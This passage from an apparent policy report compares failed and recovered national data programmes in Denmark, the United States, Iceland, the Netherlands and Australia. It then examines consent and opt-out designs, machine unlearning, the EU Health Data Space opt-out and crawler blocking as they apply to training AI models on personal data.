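In March 2017 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, urged Denmark to restore the database. It called the loss a "major reversal of transparency and public accountability", according to Science|Business' *OECD urges Denmark to get its primary care database back online* (2017). That autumn the GPs and regions agreed to resume sending selected data for selected purposes. The government followed with a pilot in which practices reported data by agreement, under the order *Bekendtgørelse om pilotprojekt om nationale dataløsninger og indberetning af oplysninger*, published by Retsinformation, the official law database. A further order in December 2023, also published there, allowed the data to be used for management, statistics and science.

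Practices began supplying data to a new national register in autumn 2025, eleven years after the old collection stopped. The Danish Health Data Authority's status report, *Data fra det almenmedicinske tilbud* (2026), describes the new register. The figures for the old database's coverage come from *Multimorbidity and Blood Pressure Control in 37 651 Hypertensive Patients*, one of the studies that used it.

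| | Old database | New register |
|---|---|---|
| Patients covered | Everyone with a coded contact, though the approvals covered four diseases | People with asthma, atrial fibrillation, diabetes, heart failure or COPD |
| Practices | 52% in April 2012; all 2,100 obliged to join by April 2013 | 99% in 2025 |
| Who holds the data | DAK-E, on behalf of one region | The Danish Health Data Authority |
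| What GPs can see | Reports on their own patients | A screen showing what their practice has reported |
| Legal basis | Approvals for separate diseases | An order covering the register |

By January 2026 the national register of GP data held diagnoses for 1.19 million people, about a fifth of the population. Research is one of its stated aims, but in February the authority was still working on how to make the data available, so researchers did not yet have a routine way to use it.

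They still had some GP data in the meantime. According to *A cohort description and comparison of four European national diabetes registries*, a diabetes register that draws on both hospitals and GPs covers more than 70,000 adults. The new register lists about 465,000 people with a type 2 diabetes code, although some of those codes may be mistakes. Denmark's hospital and prescription registers also kept running throughout.

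The new register is much narrower than the old database. It can attach a diagnosis to only about 10% of its patients' GP contacts. It also leaves out depression, one of the four conditions the old database had permission to cover. The status report gives no reason for the omission, but mental health was among the subjects that caused the most alarm in 2014.

GPs still had their own records after the old data were deleted, so the underlying history survived. The new register takes each patient's first recorded diagnosis, however old, and for COPD all diagnoses since 2018. But researchers permanently lost the continuous national series from 2007 to 2014, including measurements and prescriptions that nobody has collected again.

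The screen that shows GPs what they have reported is a sensible answer to the problem Wadmann and Hoeyer identified. The GPs' organisation also helped to develop the reporting software. *Automatisk indberetning fra almen praksis* (2024), a guide from the doctors' association, Lægeforeningen, explains who decides which data GPs report, something few GPs could have explained in 2013.

It is hard to tell how much of the eleven-year gap was due to distrust. The old database had no adequate legal basis, so the government would have needed new rules even if every patient and doctor had been content. But it could have written those rules in a year or two. Instead it moved slowly, first by negotiation, then by pilot and finally by order, which suggests that officials did not think they could simply impose a replacement.

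### United States: a platform closes and the states legislate

inBloom was a non-profit organisation that offered American states and school districts a shared place to store pupils' records. Teachers could then use learning software from different companies without entering the same data into each product. The Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation gave it about $100 million. It launched in early 2013 and announced its closure in April 2014.

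The main history is Data & Society's *The Legacy of inBloom* (2017), by Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan. Parents and campaigners feared that pupils' data could damage children's prospects or reach advertisers, and inBloom had no convincing reply. It had launched publicly and on a large scale, so it could not first fix mistakes and build up examples of its benefits on a small scale. The participating states left one by one under pressure. Nobody showed that inBloom had sold or leaked a pupil's record, so people were objecting to what might happen and to not having been asked.

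Education Week (2017) points out that most of the 18 people interviewed for the history were officials, engineers and others who saw the project mainly in terms of its benefits. The history is therefore better evidence of how insiders understood the failure than of what parents thought.

State legislatures responded quickly. Student privacy had been a matter for compliance staff and IT departments until 2014, when it abruptly became a subject for state law, according to IHEP (2019), an education policy institute. The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, which grew out of the campaign against inBloom, gives these figures:

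| Year | Bills introduced | Bills that became law |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 110 | 24 |
| 2015 | more than 180 | 28 |
| 2016 | 112 | 18 |
| 2017 | 95 | 31 |

That is about 500 bills and 101 laws in four years, though the exact numbers depend on what counts as a student privacy law. PBS's *States scramble to protect student data and privacy* gives 26 laws for 2014 instead of 24. By early 2019, at least 40 states had enacted a total of more than 120 laws since 2013, according to the Network for Public Education's *2019 State Student Privacy Report Card* (2019).

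inBloom did not cause all of this. *Student Data Privacy Legislation 2015* (2015) lists it alongside new standardised tests, concern about government overreach, and a wider debate about data that took in both the National Security Agency and the retailer Target. Many of the 2014 laws also copied one that Oklahoma had passed in 2013, before inBloom closed. The dispute probably made legislators act sooner and gave them an example to cite, but some of these laws would have come anyway.

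The laws changed how schools could share data but did not stop them from sharing it. California's law, which other states copied, forbids online education companies to sell pupils' information or use it for targeted advertising, but they can still supply software to schools. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Student Privacy State Laws* lists these measures, including a 2016 Colorado act that gave new duties to the state education department and school districts. Technology companies also signed a voluntary pledge on handling pupils' data, and Bulger and colleagues count the pledge as part of inBloom's legacy.

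Some laws went further and interfered with things parents wanted. Louisiana, one of the first states to leave inBloom, passed a strict law in 2014 with criminal penalties for improper sharing. Schools then needed a parent's permission to send a pupil's details to the state office that awards college scholarships, so a pupil could miss out on a scholarship if a parent didn't return the form.

No comparable multi-state store of pupils' records has replaced inBloom, but districts still send a great deal of data to private companies under separate contracts. Parents who opposed inBloom because companies would hold their children's data did not end that practice, though they did gain legal limits on what companies may do with the data. Those limits now also apply to products unrelated to inBloom.

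### Iceland: the database fails and the research continues

In December 1998 Iceland's parliament passed a law allowing one company to build a database of the whole population's medical records. The licence went to deCODE genetics, a Reykjavik company that planned to combine the records with family trees and genetic data and sell access to drug companies. The law presumed consent unless a person opted out. Opting out would not remove data already in the database.

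The national medical association opposed the plan, and some doctors said they would not hand over records without their patients' consent. About 20,000 people opted out, roughly 7% of the population. A similar number asked to leave the Danish database, but they made up only 0.35% of Denmark's population.

The decisive court case concerned a man who had died before the law was passed. His daughter, Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir, asked the authorities to keep his records out of the database, and they refused. In November 2003 the Supreme Court ruled in her favour. It held that she had a personal interest because her father's records could reveal hereditary traits she might share. It also found that the constitution's protection of privacy required a guarantee that people in the database could not be identified, and that the law did not do enough to provide one.

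deCODE never built the database. The ruling may not have been the only reason, since the project had already stalled over security requirements and negotiations about access to hospital records.

Meanwhile, deCODE was recruiting people for studies of particular diseases in the more ordinary way, obtaining their written consent and taking blood samples. According to the company, more than 160,000 Icelanders, well over half of the adult population, had taken part by the late 2010s. The totals do not show how many of the 20,000 refusers later volunteered. But so many people are unlikely to have agreed if Icelanders had generally objected to genetic research itself, or to deCODE.

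The need for consent also limited what deCODE could do next. Because so many Icelanders are related and the company had detailed family trees, it could estimate the genes of people who had never given a sample. In 2013 the data protection authority refused to let the company link these estimates to hospital records without those people's consent. deCODE could still study volunteers in depth, but could not use their data to recreate a database of the whole population.

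Iceland is the clearest of the five examples of recovery through individual consent, but it may also be the hardest to copy. It has fewer people than many cities, and a volunteer could easily know someone who worked at deCODE. The company had also been recruiting volunteers before the database failed, so it did not have to start from scratch.

### The Netherlands: from national law to local permission

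The Dutch national patient record was meant for treatment, not research. It would let an emergency doctor or pharmacist look up a patient's medicines and a summary of her GP record. The records would stay with the practices and pharmacies that made them, and a national switching point would show other professionals where to find them.

In late 2008 the health ministry wrote to every household and enclosed a form for people who objected. More than 400,000 people, about 2.5% of the population, returned it. NHS England did not send such a form when it announced care.data in 2014. Critics still doubted that the government could keep out unauthorised users when so many professionals would have access, and some doctors did not want the law to force them to connect. In April 2011 the Senate unanimously rejected the bill that would have made the system compulsory.

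The switching point stayed in use after an association of health care providers took it over from the government in 2012. The association changed the rules so that a GP or pharmacy could share a patient's data through the switching point only with the patient's permission. A group of GPs challenged the new arrangement in court because they thought the permission was too broad to be valid, but they lost in the Supreme Court in 2017.

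The technology that the Senate had refused to make compulsory stayed in use under a new operator, with opt-in consent. Millions of people gave permission, but when COVID-19 arrived in 2020, roughly 8 million others, almost half of the population, had not recorded a choice. The government temporarily allowed emergency doctors to consult these people's GP data, normally after asking the patient on the spot. The consent rule had made the exchange acceptable, but in an emergency it left doctors without information about patients who may have had no objection.

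The Dutch exchange offers little guidance on research or AI. A patient who lets an emergency doctor see her allergies because she expects to benefit directly may feel differently about a company that wants to train a model on the same data.

### Australia: one in ten refuse and the system carries on

Australia's national health record began in 2012 as an opt-in system. By mid-2018 only about 6 million people, roughly a quarter of the population, had a record, so doctors had little reason to check for one. The government therefore decided to create a record for everyone who did not opt out by 15 October 2018.

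The opt-out period began in July, and critics soon found weaknesses in the law behind the system, now called My Health Record. It allowed the agency that ran the system to give the police a person's data without a court order. If a patient cancelled her record, the agency would still keep it until 30 years after her death. People also worried that insurers and employers might get access, and that a violent former partner could use a child's record to find the family. The agency replied that it had never released data to the police and would insist on a court order. That reassured few people, since later managers could change the policy without a change in the law.

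The government extended the deadline twice, to the end of January 2019, and changed the law in the meantime. The amended law required police to get a court order for access, allowed permanent deletion, barred insurers and employers from using the data, and tightened the rules for parents who might be a danger to their children. About 2.5 million people, around 10% of those eligible, opted out.

Australia's refusal rate was the highest of the four available, but the government never closed the system. The number of records rose from about 6 million to more than 22 million. Many were of little use at first, and about a year after the deadline around half were still empty. In 2025 parliament passed a law requiring laboratories and imaging clinics to upload results by default, which suggests voluntary uploading had not filled the gaps.

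Although use of the records for patient care recovered, their use for research has moved much more slowly. The government published a framework for research use in 2018, and people can refuse this use and still keep a record. But years later, researchers still had no routine access to the data.

### The five cases compared

| Country | Purpose and trigger | Refusals | Outcome | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
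| Denmark | Better GP care, then research and management; GPs' revolt and unauthorised data | about 20,000 (0.35%) | Collection stopped in 2014 and the data deleted in 2015 | A register limited to five conditions, from 2025; research access still being arranged |
| United States | Shared pupil records; parents' fear of commercial use | No national count | Closed in 2014 | Separate contracts with companies, under new state laws; no shared platform |
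| Iceland | Commercial health and genetic research; presumed consent | about 20,000 (7%) | Never built; Supreme Court ruling in 2003 | Large studies of volunteers; no use of estimated genes without consent |
| Netherlands | Patient care; security and compulsory connection | more than 400,000 (2.5%) | Senate rejected the law in 2011 | Exchange with permission; no routine sharing for people who gave no answer |
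| Australia | Patient care; police access and no deletion | about 2.5 million (10%) | System kept, law changed in 2018 | Records for about 90% of people; research use delayed |

Refusal rates do not predict which programmes closed. The Danish database collapsed even though Denmark had the lowest rate, and Australia's system went ahead with the highest. Wadmann and Hoeyer call the Danish dispute fiercer than similar ones in Australia, England and the Netherlands. That may be true of the news coverage and doctors' anger, but a far smaller share of people in Denmark asked to leave.

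An opt-out may sometimes protect a programme by letting its opponents leave without closing it for everyone. New York's education department would not let parents withdraw their children's data from inBloom, so parents could remove it only by making the whole state leave. But Iceland and the Netherlands offered an opt-out and still had to abandon their plans, so opt-outs explain at most part of the difference.

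### What separates closure from recovery

Deleting the data seems to settle an old dispute but do little to revive a programme. In Denmark, deletion removed records that the region had no right to hold. Parliament justified it as a way to restore trust, but the new register did not begin for another ten years. In Australia, the right to delete probably helped more, because patients who could erase their records later had less reason to opt out.

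New laws followed in almost every case, so a new law alone cannot explain why some programmes recovered. The content of the law matters more. Australia's amendments addressed specific complaints while people could still opt out. Denmark's 2015 law dealt only with the old data, and the legal basis for a future database came eight years later. The American laws restricted companies and schools but created no replacement for inBloom.

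A change of operator helped in the Netherlands, where doctors and pharmacists ran the exchange after the government withdrew. Denmark also moved its GP data to a different body. But deCODE recovered in Iceland under the same name and founder, and the same agency ran My Health Record before and after the dispute. These cases are relevant to the argument over Palantir because they suggest that a new operator is not always necessary, and is unlikely to be enough when people object to the terms.

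Individual consent has worked best in programmes that don't need everyone to take part. Genetic researchers can learn a great deal from volunteers, but a doctor in an emergency department needs the record of whichever patient comes in. The Dutch experience in 2020 shows the problem when that patient has never answered the consent question. Individual consent is not the only option, since Denmark and Australia both rebuilt or expanded their systems without asking each person to opt in.

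People probably care what a programme is for. Skovgaard, Wadmann and Hoeyer (2019), in *A review of attitudes towards the reuse of health data*, examined 29 studies from the European Union, which then included the UK. Most people in the studies supported the reuse of health data if they believed it served the common good, and many disliked use by insurers or for profit. But most of the studies came from the UK, and they found that few people knew how their data were already being used.

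GPs could see every day that Denmark's database was useful to them, yet some of those who had relied on it most helped to end it. My Health Record, by contrast, survived although half of its records were empty. The Danish GPs' experience suggests that even a highly valued benefit does not make up for uses that people have not agreed to.

The clearest common feature of the recoveries is that each successor dropped or limited what people had objected to most. Denmark collected fewer conditions and showed GPs what they were sending. deCODE studied only people who had agreed, the Dutch exchange made participation voluntary, and Australia required a court order for police access. inBloom's opponents objected to the shared data store itself, so few changes could have satisfied them without removing it. Schools also had little reason to defend the store, because they could buy the same kinds of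 software without it.

### Why five cases cannot establish a rule

Hindsight may partly explain this pattern. Anyone who knows that a programme recovered can pick out a concession and call it decisive. Five countries are also too few to test the alternatives. Five possible causes, each either present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and five countries can cover at most five of them. Several explanations will therefore fit all the cases equally well.

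The programmes also differed in ways unrelated to trust. Two were for treating patients, one was for schools, and one was a commercial venture in a country of fewer than 300,000 people. These cases are also well known because the disputes were dramatic. Researchers are less likely to study a programme that failed and was quietly forgotten, so a list of famous failures will exaggerate how often failure has lasting effects.

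Australia's 2016 census is a counterexample. The national statistics office announced that it would keep people's names and addresses longer than before so it could link census answers to other records. Privacy campaigners objected, and several senators said they would withhold their names. On census night, the website for submitting answers went down and stayed offline for almost two days.

Even so, about 95% of households responded in 2016. In 2021 about 96% did, and the website worked. If distrust had carried over strongly, the response rate should have fallen, especially since the dispute over My Health Record happened in between.

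People can be fined for not answering the census, so some may have taken part despite their distrust. They may also have given less accurate answers, which a response rate would not reveal. But the same law applied in both years and did not prevent the 2016 protests. A national data programme can fail badly in public and still get almost everyone's cooperation the next time.

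## Consent and opt-outs when data trains a model

Denmark's deletion of its unauthorised GP data in 2015 prevented any further use of that copy. If researchers had already trained an AI model on the data, the deletion would not have changed the model. A consent system for AI training therefore has to specify when people can refuse as well as what they can refuse.

### Six designs

| Design | What a person does | Participation where known | Main cost or bias |
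|---|---|---|---|
| Specific opt-in | Agrees to each project | 84% on average across studies, but 21% in one | Contacting everyone each time; better-off people agree more often |
| Broad consent | Agrees once to future research | 59% and 87% in two German studies | Staff time; misses people who are very ill or don't speak the language |
| Dynamic consent | Changes her choices online as projects come up | No national figure | A permanent platform; favours people who keep using it |
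| Single opt-out | Registers one refusal | 90% to over 99% in national programmes | Cheap, but includes people who never heard of it |
| Opt-out by purpose or user | Picks the uses she refuses | Not known | More complex software and harder choices |
| Public oversight only | Nothing | Close to 100% | Least bias, but no way out for objectors |

The choice between opt-in and opt-out mostly determines whether data from people who never answer is used. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, a 2023 review of 15 studies that reused routine health records, found that an average of 84% of people agreed when asked to opt in. In the only study that relied on an opt-out alone, 96.8% stayed in. The gap was far wider in a study that used both methods, where 21% of one group opted in and 95.6% of the other stayed in under an opt-out.

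The average of 84% is probably high largely because it includes people who already had some contact with researchers or a clinic. A national programme writing to strangers should expect a lower figure. People who opted in were also more likely to be male, well educated and well paid, so a model trained on their records would learn less about everyone else. Specific consent would also be expensive, because it would require a new letter for each project. NHS England expected to pay £18 million to write to every patient just once about care.data.

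Broad consent avoids repeated letters asking for consent. Germany's university hospitals use a standard broad consent form that covers clinical data, insurance data and biological samples, and does not limit research to particular diseases. Acceptance varies between groups. *Ethical, Legal, and Practical Concerns* cites one study in which 58.9% of a hospital's outpatients accepted broad consent, and another in which 86.9% of people in a cancer registry did.

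Some patients are unable to consent. *Broad consent in the emergency department* describes a trial of the German broad consent form in four emergency departments. Staff approached 1,138 patients and found only 553 (48.6%) capable of consenting. Among 353 who could not, the most common reasons were a language barrier (35.4%) and difficulty understanding the study (21.5%). Training data from those who signed would include few patients who arrive confused or speak little German, though the model might later help to treat them. Withdrawing is also laborious, because each German hospital keeps its own consent records. According to *Implementing informed consent in federated medical research*, someone who has joined at several hospitals must withdraw at each one.

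Dynamic consent replaces the single signature with a continuing exchange. *Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy in research* describes a cycle in which researchers explain a project, the participant agrees online, and the researchers report results or propose a new use. The participant can then change their choices or leave. A programme in Queensland, Australia, has built such a platform. *Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform* reports that the platform's developers interviewed 13 consumers, who liked the idea. So few people, all of whom agreed to an interview about consent, cannot show how a whole population would behave. Many people would presumably ignore the messages, and the programme would still have to decide whether to treat silence as consent.

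When patients opt out of a model's training data, developers still need to check whether the model works for those patients. Dynamic consent could help by letting a patient keep her record out of training but allow researchers to test the finished model on it.

A single opt-out requires much less effort, since only people who object have to do anything. But it also treats anyone who objects to one use as objecting to all of them. When NHS Digital designed an online version of the type 1 opt-out, it considered letting patients allow NHS planning but refuse research by other organisations. Thorne-Marsh reports that people who tried the prototype wanted more than a yes-or-no choice. In a related survey, almost 75% of people thought patient data should help the NHS improve services, but support dropped significantly for use by organisations outside the NHS.

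Such choices can easily confuse people. In the same testing, some testers thought that accepting cookies on the NHS website meant sharing their medical data. *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026), a non-binding guide for European authorities, recommends offering only a few levels that reflect real differences in sensitivity and public expectations. A choice between the NHS and outside companies would probably meet that standard, but one between AI and other research might not, because few patients could tell AI from ordinary statistics.

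The remaining option is to use the data without asking anyone and rely on public oversight. Researchers in Denmark can use the national hospital registers without patients' consent, and the registers cover almost everyone. This gives the most representative data and requires nothing of patients, but the authorities can no longer count refusals as a warning that people are unhappy.

### Why training strains all of them

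Each design assumes that someone can describe how the data will be used before people decide, which is difficult for a general model. Patients can give specific consent to a study of heart attacks, but a model like Foresight forecasts thousands of conditions, and its developers may not know which forecasts will be useful. A patient who signed a broad consent form in 2018 could hardly have imagined a generative model trained on her medical history.

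Opt-outs by purpose face a related problem. Suppose a patient allows the NHS to use her data for planning but refuses commercial research. The NHS trains a planning model on her record and later licenses it to a company. The company never receives her record, but it benefits from a model trained on it. To respect her choice, the NHS would have to restrict the model as well as the data.

Consent that people can change over time loses much of its value once training starts. A participant who withdraws from an ordinary study can expect researchers to leave her out of the next analysis, but if a model has already been trained on her record, every later use of the model still draws on it. Public oversight faces a similar problem, because a committee must approve training before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

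Opt-outs often do not cover de-identified data, as with the national opt-out and Foresight. In a 2021 note to a government review, medConfidential argued that replacing or removing a patient's name is itself a use of her data, and that she should be able to refuse it. Honouring a refusal is practical because the organisation that removes the names knows whose records they are, so it could take out refusers' records before removing the names.

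A developer who receives refusals after training can retrain the model without those records. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls this the gold standard but too expensive for modern language models. Retraining is affordable for some models, however. Eight processors trained Foresight in four days, or 768 processor-hours, so another run would cost about £2,300 at an assumed rental price of £3 per processor-hour. If that run took account of all 60,000 people who joined England's national opt-out register over four months in 2026, the computing would cost about 4p per person.

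Staff would also have to test the new version, and a model in medical use might need new approval, so the full cost would be much higher. Even so, the developers of a model this size could realistically promise to retrain it once or twice a year without the data of anyone who had refused by then, and to withdraw the old version. The companies behind the largest language models could not easily do the same.

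### Making a model forget

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) review research up to August 2026 and distinguish exact from approximate methods. Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Unlearning is therefore exact if it can produce the same models, with the same probabilities, as retraining without the data.

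In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed an exact method for removing people's data from a trained model. Developers split the data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine the predictions. To remove one patient, they retrain only the model that used her record, which takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain all 20. This works well for occasional requests. But if 60,000 people refuse during a controversy, their records will be spread across all 20 parts and the developers will have to retrain every model. Each model also learns from less data than a single model would, which can make its predictions worse.

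Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead. Most try to make this total as small as possible:

total = a × forgetting loss + b × retaining loss + c × distance from the original model

The letters are weights that the developers choose. In a common version, the forgetting loss is small if the model predicts the removed records badly. The retaining loss is small if the model still predicts the remaining records well, and the last term discourages large changes to the model.

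After a model unlearns a patient's record, it should predict that record about as well as a model that was never trained on it. Suppose a patient has diabetes and her next entry is a prescription for metformin, the usual first drug. A model that was never trained on her record might give that entry a 60% chance, because the prescription is so common. If the "unlearned" model gives it 2%, it has not returned to its earlier state, and the odd prediction could reveal that someone asked for her record to be removed.

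To measure forgetting properly, researchers need a model that was never trained on the data. A test called TOFU makes this possible by using invented authors. Researchers train a language model on questions and answers about these authors, make it forget some of them, and compare it with a model that was never trained on the forgotten ones.

Researchers can often recover information that a model was meant to unlearn. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites studies that recovered it by rephrasing a question or translating it into another language. In other studies, the information returned when researchers trained the model on related material or stored its parameters with fewer digits to save memory. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an even simpler method, which recovered private information from the scores a model gives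 to each possible next word, without further training or access to the model's inner workings.

Most of this research is on models that write text, so its findings may not fully apply to medical forecasting. But a model like Foresight is built to output a probability for each possible next event, much like those scores. Its developers would have to test for this weakness before telling patients that unlearning had worked.

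Published success rates for unlearning are hard to compare because researchers use different models, data and measures, as *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) points out. Another survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness. Xu and colleagues add that testing the model alone is not enough, because the same information may survive in search indexes, saved conversations or other connected systems, and a later update can bring it back into the model. They also distinguish removing a record's influence from blocking an answer, which can leave the information recoverable.

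Developers can train a model with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the model. This protects even people who never think to refuse, but it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, especially for small groups. It also doesn't remove a patient's record if she later asks, so it may be enough for someone who fears exposure but not for someone who objects to the project itself.

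The evidence up to late 2026 suggests that a programme that wants to keep its word should promise to remove data from a model after training only if it is prepared to retrain the model.

### The European right to opt out

The European Health Data Space (EHDS) is a 2025 European Union law that will require hospitals, registries and other organisations to make health data available for secondary use. National authorities called health data access bodies will issue permits, and approved users will analyse the data in secure environments.

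The law explicitly permits using the data to train AI, listing "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including AI systems, as a form of scientific research. The research must contribute to public health or to the quality and safety of care, and aim to benefit patients, health professionals or administrators. Companies can apply to use the data, but nobody may use it to set insurance terms, make job offers or advertise. These bans directly address some of the fears about care.data.

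Anyone can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can later reverse the decision. The law applies in stages:

- **26 March 2027:** The law begins to apply in general, and countries must have named their access bodies.
- **26 March 2029:** The rules on secondary use take effect, including the right to opt out.
- **26 March 2031:** Secondary use extends to genetic data, clinical trials and research cohorts, among other data.
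- **26 March 2033:** The European Commission must have reviewed how people use the opt-out and how it affects research, public health and rights.

For AI, the most important limit on an opt-out is that it does not affect existing permits. A permit can last ten years and be extended once for up to another ten. Suppose an access body approves an AI project in May 2029 and a patient opts out in June. The developers could still include her record in a training run that starts in July, and keep using it until 2049. Misek and colleagues defend the rule because nobody could check an analysis if the data behind it kept changing. That is a good reason to preserve a completed study's data, but a weaker one for including someone's record in training that has not begun.

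Countries may also pass laws that let some applicants access the data of people who opted out. The applicant must be a public health body, or be working for a public authority, and must show that it cannot get equivalent data in time by other means. The purpose must be public health, policymaking, official statistics or research "for important reasons of public interest". A government might argue that a national AI model qualifies, even if a company builds it on its behalf.

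The EHDS opt-out covers pseudonymised data if the organisation applying the opt-out can still identify the person, but it does not cover anonymised data. Misek and colleagues also count anonymising data for the EHDS as a use that people can refuse, so the records of people who opt out should be removed before anonymisation starts. This is close to what medConfidential wanted in England, and stronger than the national data opt-out was for Foresight. The protection depends on the definition of personal data, and a narrower definition could reduce what the opt-out covers even if the right itself did not change. In February 2026 CPME, which represents European doctors, opposed amendments to EU digital law that could change the definition.

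Users may take only non-personal data out of a secure environment. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Access bodies may therefore have to test each trained model for memorised records before users can take it out.

An opt-out also applies only in the country where it is made, so a Belgian treated in France would have to opt out in both countries. In BBMRI-ERIC's *Opt-out from secondary use under the EHDS Regulation* (2025), patient advocates call for countries to apply the right in similar ways. Each country can decide whether to let people opt out by purpose or type of data. A country that wanted to let people refuse only AI training would have to separate training from other scientific research. It would also have to separate training from testing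 if it still wanted to use those people's data to check a finished model.

Research outside the European Health Data Space (EHDS) continues under other laws, so a hospital could still train a model on the records of a patient who had opted out of the EHDS. Patients may also not hear about EHDS projects, because the law requires access bodies to publish their permits but not to notify each person. Li (2026) argues that the right to opt out means little unless people know that others may use their data and have a real opportunity to act.

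Health and drug industry groups warned of "scientific damage" when the EU was considering an opt-out, according to Citeline's *EU Health Data Access Proposal Should Not Include Opt-Out Model, Pharma Says*. But even if no patients opted out, the data might leave out many small GP practices, because the law exempts organisations with fewer than ten staff unless a country decides otherwise.

### Posts, articles and crawlers

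Companies that train general AI models also use web data, most of which no public body controls. Meta came closest to offering people an ordinary opt-out. In June 2024, it paused a plan to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU after the Irish privacy regulator asked it to. It announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead, and started on 27 May, a few days after a German court refused a consumer group's request for an injunction.

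Meta relied on its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis and did not ask for consent. Users could object through an online form, this time without giving reasons. They had about six weeks between the announcement and the start of training, almost the same as English patients had in 2021. Because the date was known, people could at least refuse in time. But an objection covered only a user's own posts. Meta could still use a friend's public post about someone's illness, even if the person who was ill had never had an account.

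In December 2024 the UK government proposed letting AI developers copy any work they could lawfully access to train models, unless the copyright owner had opted out by reserving their rights. More than 11,500 people and organisations responded. Of those who used the online survey, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and 3% backed the government's plan. Respondents chose to take part and many worked in the creative industries, so the survey was not a representative poll of the public. In March 2026 ministers said the opt-out was no longer their preferred option.

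Writers and artists objected to the plan partly for practical reasons that patients would recognise. They would have to opt out themselves, and they could not do so for every copy of their work. A photographer can add a notice to her own website, but not to other sites that have reposted her picture.

Website owners can refuse crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, simply by listing them in a file called robots.txt, which crawlers are supposed to read first. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) tracked these files across 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training datasets. Within about a year, owners had fully restricted more than 5% of all the text in one of the datasets, C4, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

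Blocking has since become much more common, at least among news sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), by Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, found that the share of reputable news sites barring at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to about 60% in May 2025. Only 9% of misinformation sites did so. A developer who obeys every opt-out would therefore lose reliable text faster than unreliable text. However, TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, reported that AI bots ignored robots.txt in about 13% of their requests in the second quarter of 2025. In July 2025 the internet company Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers, using a block that does not depend on the crawler's cooperation.

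Site owners make these refusals, and the people described on a site may want something else. A woman who writes about her depression on a patients' forum might want her post to help train a medical chatbot, or she might object. The forum can bar crawlers or sell access to her post without asking her. Reddit blocks most crawlers but sells Google and OpenAI access to its users' posts.

Website owners also block crawlers to get paid or to reduce the load on their servers. The rise in blocking is therefore good evidence that publishers object to the terms on offer, but poor evidence that the public has withdrawn its acceptance. A count of patients' opt-outs is better evidence of public withdrawal, because each opt-out normally represents one person's choice.

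### Respect and duty

Some people think individuals should control any use of their data, however useful it is to others. medConfidential, for example, argues that researchers should work only with the records of patients who are willing to share them. It also wants the NHS App to show patients every project. On this view, taking a person's medical history without asking treats her as a resource and is wrong even if nothing leaks and the research succeeds. She may have confided in her doctor on the understanding that the information was for her care.

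Others think patients have a duty to contribute. The philosopher John Harris argued in *Scientific research is a moral duty* (2005) that people who accept the benefits of medical research should be willing to support it. By this reasoning, a patient who takes a well-tested drug but withholds her own record is relying unfairly on earlier patients' data. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian applied another argument to health records in 2016. They reasoned that people ought to prevent serious harm to others when doing so places very little burden on them, and that letting researchers use a well-protected record may be almost no burden.

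The argument that patients should leave their data in because doing so burdens them little is weaker for AI training than it looks. One record among 57 million barely changes a model, so a single patient usually does little good by staying in. The record of a patient with a rare disease might matter a great deal, but it is also easier to recognise. The argument from fairness avoids this weakness because it depends on what would happen if everyone refused.

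The risk is also not small for everyone. A woman hiding from a violent former partner, or a migrant who fears that health records will reach immigration officials, faces far more risk than the average patient. A duty to support research in general doesn't imply a duty to support any particular project. Foresight's developers had published no performance figures when NHS England paused it, so its benefit to other patients was still unproven.

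If patients have a duty to share their data because research benefits everyone, the organisations that use the data should in return be able to show that patients benefit and that a company does not keep most of the gain. People who defend this duty therefore have reason to object to some of the same projects as people who defend individual control over data.

An opt-out is a compromise between the two views. Taking part is the norm, but objectors can refuse, much as a society can consider giving blood a duty without forcing anyone to give. The compromise works only if people know about the opt-out and can use it in time, and training a model makes both harder.

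### Does easier refusal mean fewer refusals?

*Participant characteristics and reasons for non-consent to health information linkage for research* reports that many studies have found people more willing to share data if they have choice, transparency, feedback and continuing control. These findings give some support to a common argument for generous opt-outs, that people who understand a scheme and can easily refuse will feel less need to. But they concern people who are asked for consent, and do not show that fewer people will leave a scheme that includes them by default.

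Making refusal easier has two opposite effects. It may reassure people, so that fewer want to refuse, but it also helps those who do want to refuse to finish the process:

share refusing = share who want to refuse × share of those who manage it

Suppose 12% of patients want to refuse and 40% of them manage it, so 4.8% opt out. If a better form raises the success rate to 80%, the opt-out rate will fall only if reassurance cuts the share who want to refuse by more than half, to below 6%.

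England's national opt-out register barely grew in the months after the online service opened in 2018, so making it easy to refuse did not by itself cause a rush of opt-outs. The rush came in June 2021, when the news gave people a reason to use the service.

Clearer explanations could increase or reduce refusals. They should reassure patients who wrongly believe that insurers can look up their names, but some patients will learn about a use they dislike. The online type 1 opt-out service might have provided better evidence, but NHS Digital paused it before launch. A future programme could test the effects of an easier form and a clearer explanation by randomly giving GP practices either, both or neither, and then counting refusals.

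The claim that making refusal easier reduces opt-outs is so far unproven, and in the short term easier refusal seems more likely to increase them. Misek and colleagues advise authorities not to suggest that better understanding should lead to fewer opt-outs, although they also hope that good information will prevent unnecessary ones. An authority that makes refusal easy only to keep opt-outs down will be tempted to make it harder again when they rise.

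## Rules and institutions for regaining trust

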